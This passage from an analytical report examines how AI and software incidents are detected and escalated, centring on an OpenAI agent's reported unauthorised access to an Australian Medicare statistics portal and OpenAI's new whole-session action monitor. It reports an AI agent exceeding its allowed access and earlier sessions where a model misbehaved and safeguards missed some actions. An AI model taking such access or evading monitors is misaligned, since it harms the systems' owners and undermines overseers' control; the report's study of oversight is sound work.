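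OpenAI also added a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions. A control that approves or blocks one action at a time can miss a series of steps that each look acceptable but lead to a result nobody would approve. When the monitor detects a possible problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what has happened and decides whether the agent may continue.

But the user may not be the best person to make that decision. Someone who has waited two days for an agent to finish a task has a reason to treat the alarm as false. The post does not mention alerting anyone outside the session. If the invented lender used a similar monitor, a loan officer with a target to meet could dismiss its warnings without anyone in the risk function learning of them. The lender could avoid this by reporting every pause, and every decision to continue, to the duty risk officer.

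Before it restored access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. The company did not publish the numbers, and it notes that a replayed session does not always take the same course. The replays are also an easy test in one respect, because the designers built the safeguards after studying similar incidents. OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. It did not date the first incident, the pause or the return, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection or the decision took.

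By the time OpenAI published that post, the second case had already happened without its knowledge. An agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to patients' records. On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of messages about the incident, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of this timeline. Dates and times are Australian, so the first is 18 June in most other reports:

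| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gains access |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the e-mail in a daily check |
| 14 September | They begin to test whether the reported weakness is real |
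| 15 September | They confirm it |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |

The news reached the Prime Minister's office about 92 days after the access. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the incident and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine to pass the news on to that office.

OpenAI had kept records detailed enough to reconstruct its agent's access to an Australian government health portal weeks later, but no alarm had alerted anyone at the time. The company found the incident in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. According to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a blog that compiles reports on AI incidents, OpenAI was reviewing earlier activity because of a separate incident in July that involved the AI company Hugging Face. Without that incident, the discovery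 might have come later or not at all. Government systems had not detected the access either, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

The 29 days between discovery and notice are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI's security team knew. According to Bot Mutiny, the company said that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Only Services Australia could repair the portal, and the weakness was still there when its staff checked on 15 September. A short early message would have been less useful than a complete report, but it would have let them start a month earlier.

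The choice of channel added to the delay. OpenAI wrote to an address for public reports of security problems, which staff checked once a day. The e-mail waited almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and had not mentioned the incident, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). The article does not establish whether Altman knew of it by then. If another organisation has to make the repair, the escalation path should include a named contact there and a time limit for the first message.

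OpenAI has since told an Australian parliamentary committee that it monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said this allowed the company to notify New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement on 29 days, but the evidence is the company's own testimony about a single incident.

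Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies have until now been free to decide whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report them. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which include mandatory reporting within a set time, some protection for companies that report promptly, and a new regulator. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that the length of the reporting period is still unclear. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could have shortened the 29 days but not the 54.

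### How cases come to public attention

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a warning can fail to produce a response, and it often shows how. At Knight, a system sent 97 e-mails naming the faulty program, and no one acted on them. This case does not show how many firms ignore such messages, or how often Knight's staff had caught other faults in time.

Counting published cases would not answer these questions, because failures are more likely than successes to become public. Suppose lenders like the one in the invented example have 1,000 serious model faults. In 800, staff stop the model within a day, and 1% of these incidents become public. In the other 200, nobody acts on the warning, and 20% become public after customers are harmed. A researcher who collected every published case would find eight successes and 40 failures, and might conclude that warnings fail 83% of the time,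 when the true figure is 20%.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. A company that writes about its own incident has usually found and repaired the cause, so its account is likely to end well. Faults that go undetected because of poor telemetry produce no account, so published cases probably understate how often poor telemetry is to blame. The Medicare case nearly stayed hidden for this reason. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards told the parliamentary committee that after the Hugging Face incident the company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. A company that had never searched could also have said truthfully that it knew of none, but its answer would have been much weaker evidence.

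Wong and colleagues had data on sepsis alerts from 24 hospitals and found that the share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals and varied more at the smaller ones. But the only pause they describe is Michigan's, and they give only numbers for the other hospitals. A less selective record would also include what every other hospital did with its alerts and how its patients fared, so that readers could judge whether the pause helped.

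Hindsight also distorts these cases. Investigators start from a known disaster and look for earlier signs of it, but they seldom count similar signs that led to nothing. Knight's e-mails and the GPT-4o testers' unease may therefore look like clearer warnings now than they were at the time.

The cases leave the right to intervene largely untested. None of the six accounts describes a risk function stopping a model, or trying and failing to stop one, over the objections of the people who ran it. Michigan's committee comes closest, but the model's users there wanted the alerts to stop. When the invented lender's credit model failed, managers spent five of the 18 days deciding what to do, and no published timeline here contains a delay quite like that. The long delays in the published timelines came before anyone had recognised or explained the fault, or before the company told the outside organisation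 that could repair it. Disputes over stopping a model may be absent from these accounts because they are rare, or because firms leave them out of their post-mortems.

### The six cases compared

| Case | What was recorded | Who received it | Who could act | How long each step took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 97 automated e-mails, and positions on a screen without their limits | Staff who did not treat the e-mails as alerts, and senior staff who saw the positions | Technology staff, without guidance on when to disconnect | 89 minutes from the first e-mail to the market's opening, then about 45 until the orders stopped |
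| University of Michigan, 2020 | Sepsis alerts, and nurses' complaints about their number | The hospital's clinical AI committee | The same committee | Three to four weeks from the first COVID-19 admission to the pause; time from the first complaint not published |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2025 | Good test scores and user ratings, and some testers' unease | The people deciding on the release | The same people | About three days from the start of the release to recognising the fault, then about two to complete the rollback |
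| Anthropic, 2025 | Users' complaints, evaluations that missed the faults, and conversations that engineers could seldom read | Anthropic's staff | Engineers, who could fix or roll back changes | 30 days from the start of the first fault to the release of a fix, eight for the second fault, and nine to 18 for the third, depending on the model |
| OpenAI's internal agent, 2026 | Sessions in a limited, monitored trial | OpenAI, and now also the user of the session | OpenAI, which paused access; a monitor can now pause a session | Not published, except that access had resumed several weeks before 20 July |
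| The Medicare portal, 2026 | OpenAI's records of the agent's runs, and later an e-mail | OpenAI's security team, then the agency's cybersecurity staff | OpenAI for the agent, and Services Australia for the portal | 54 days to discovery, 29 more to the notice, and nine more to the Prime Minister's office |
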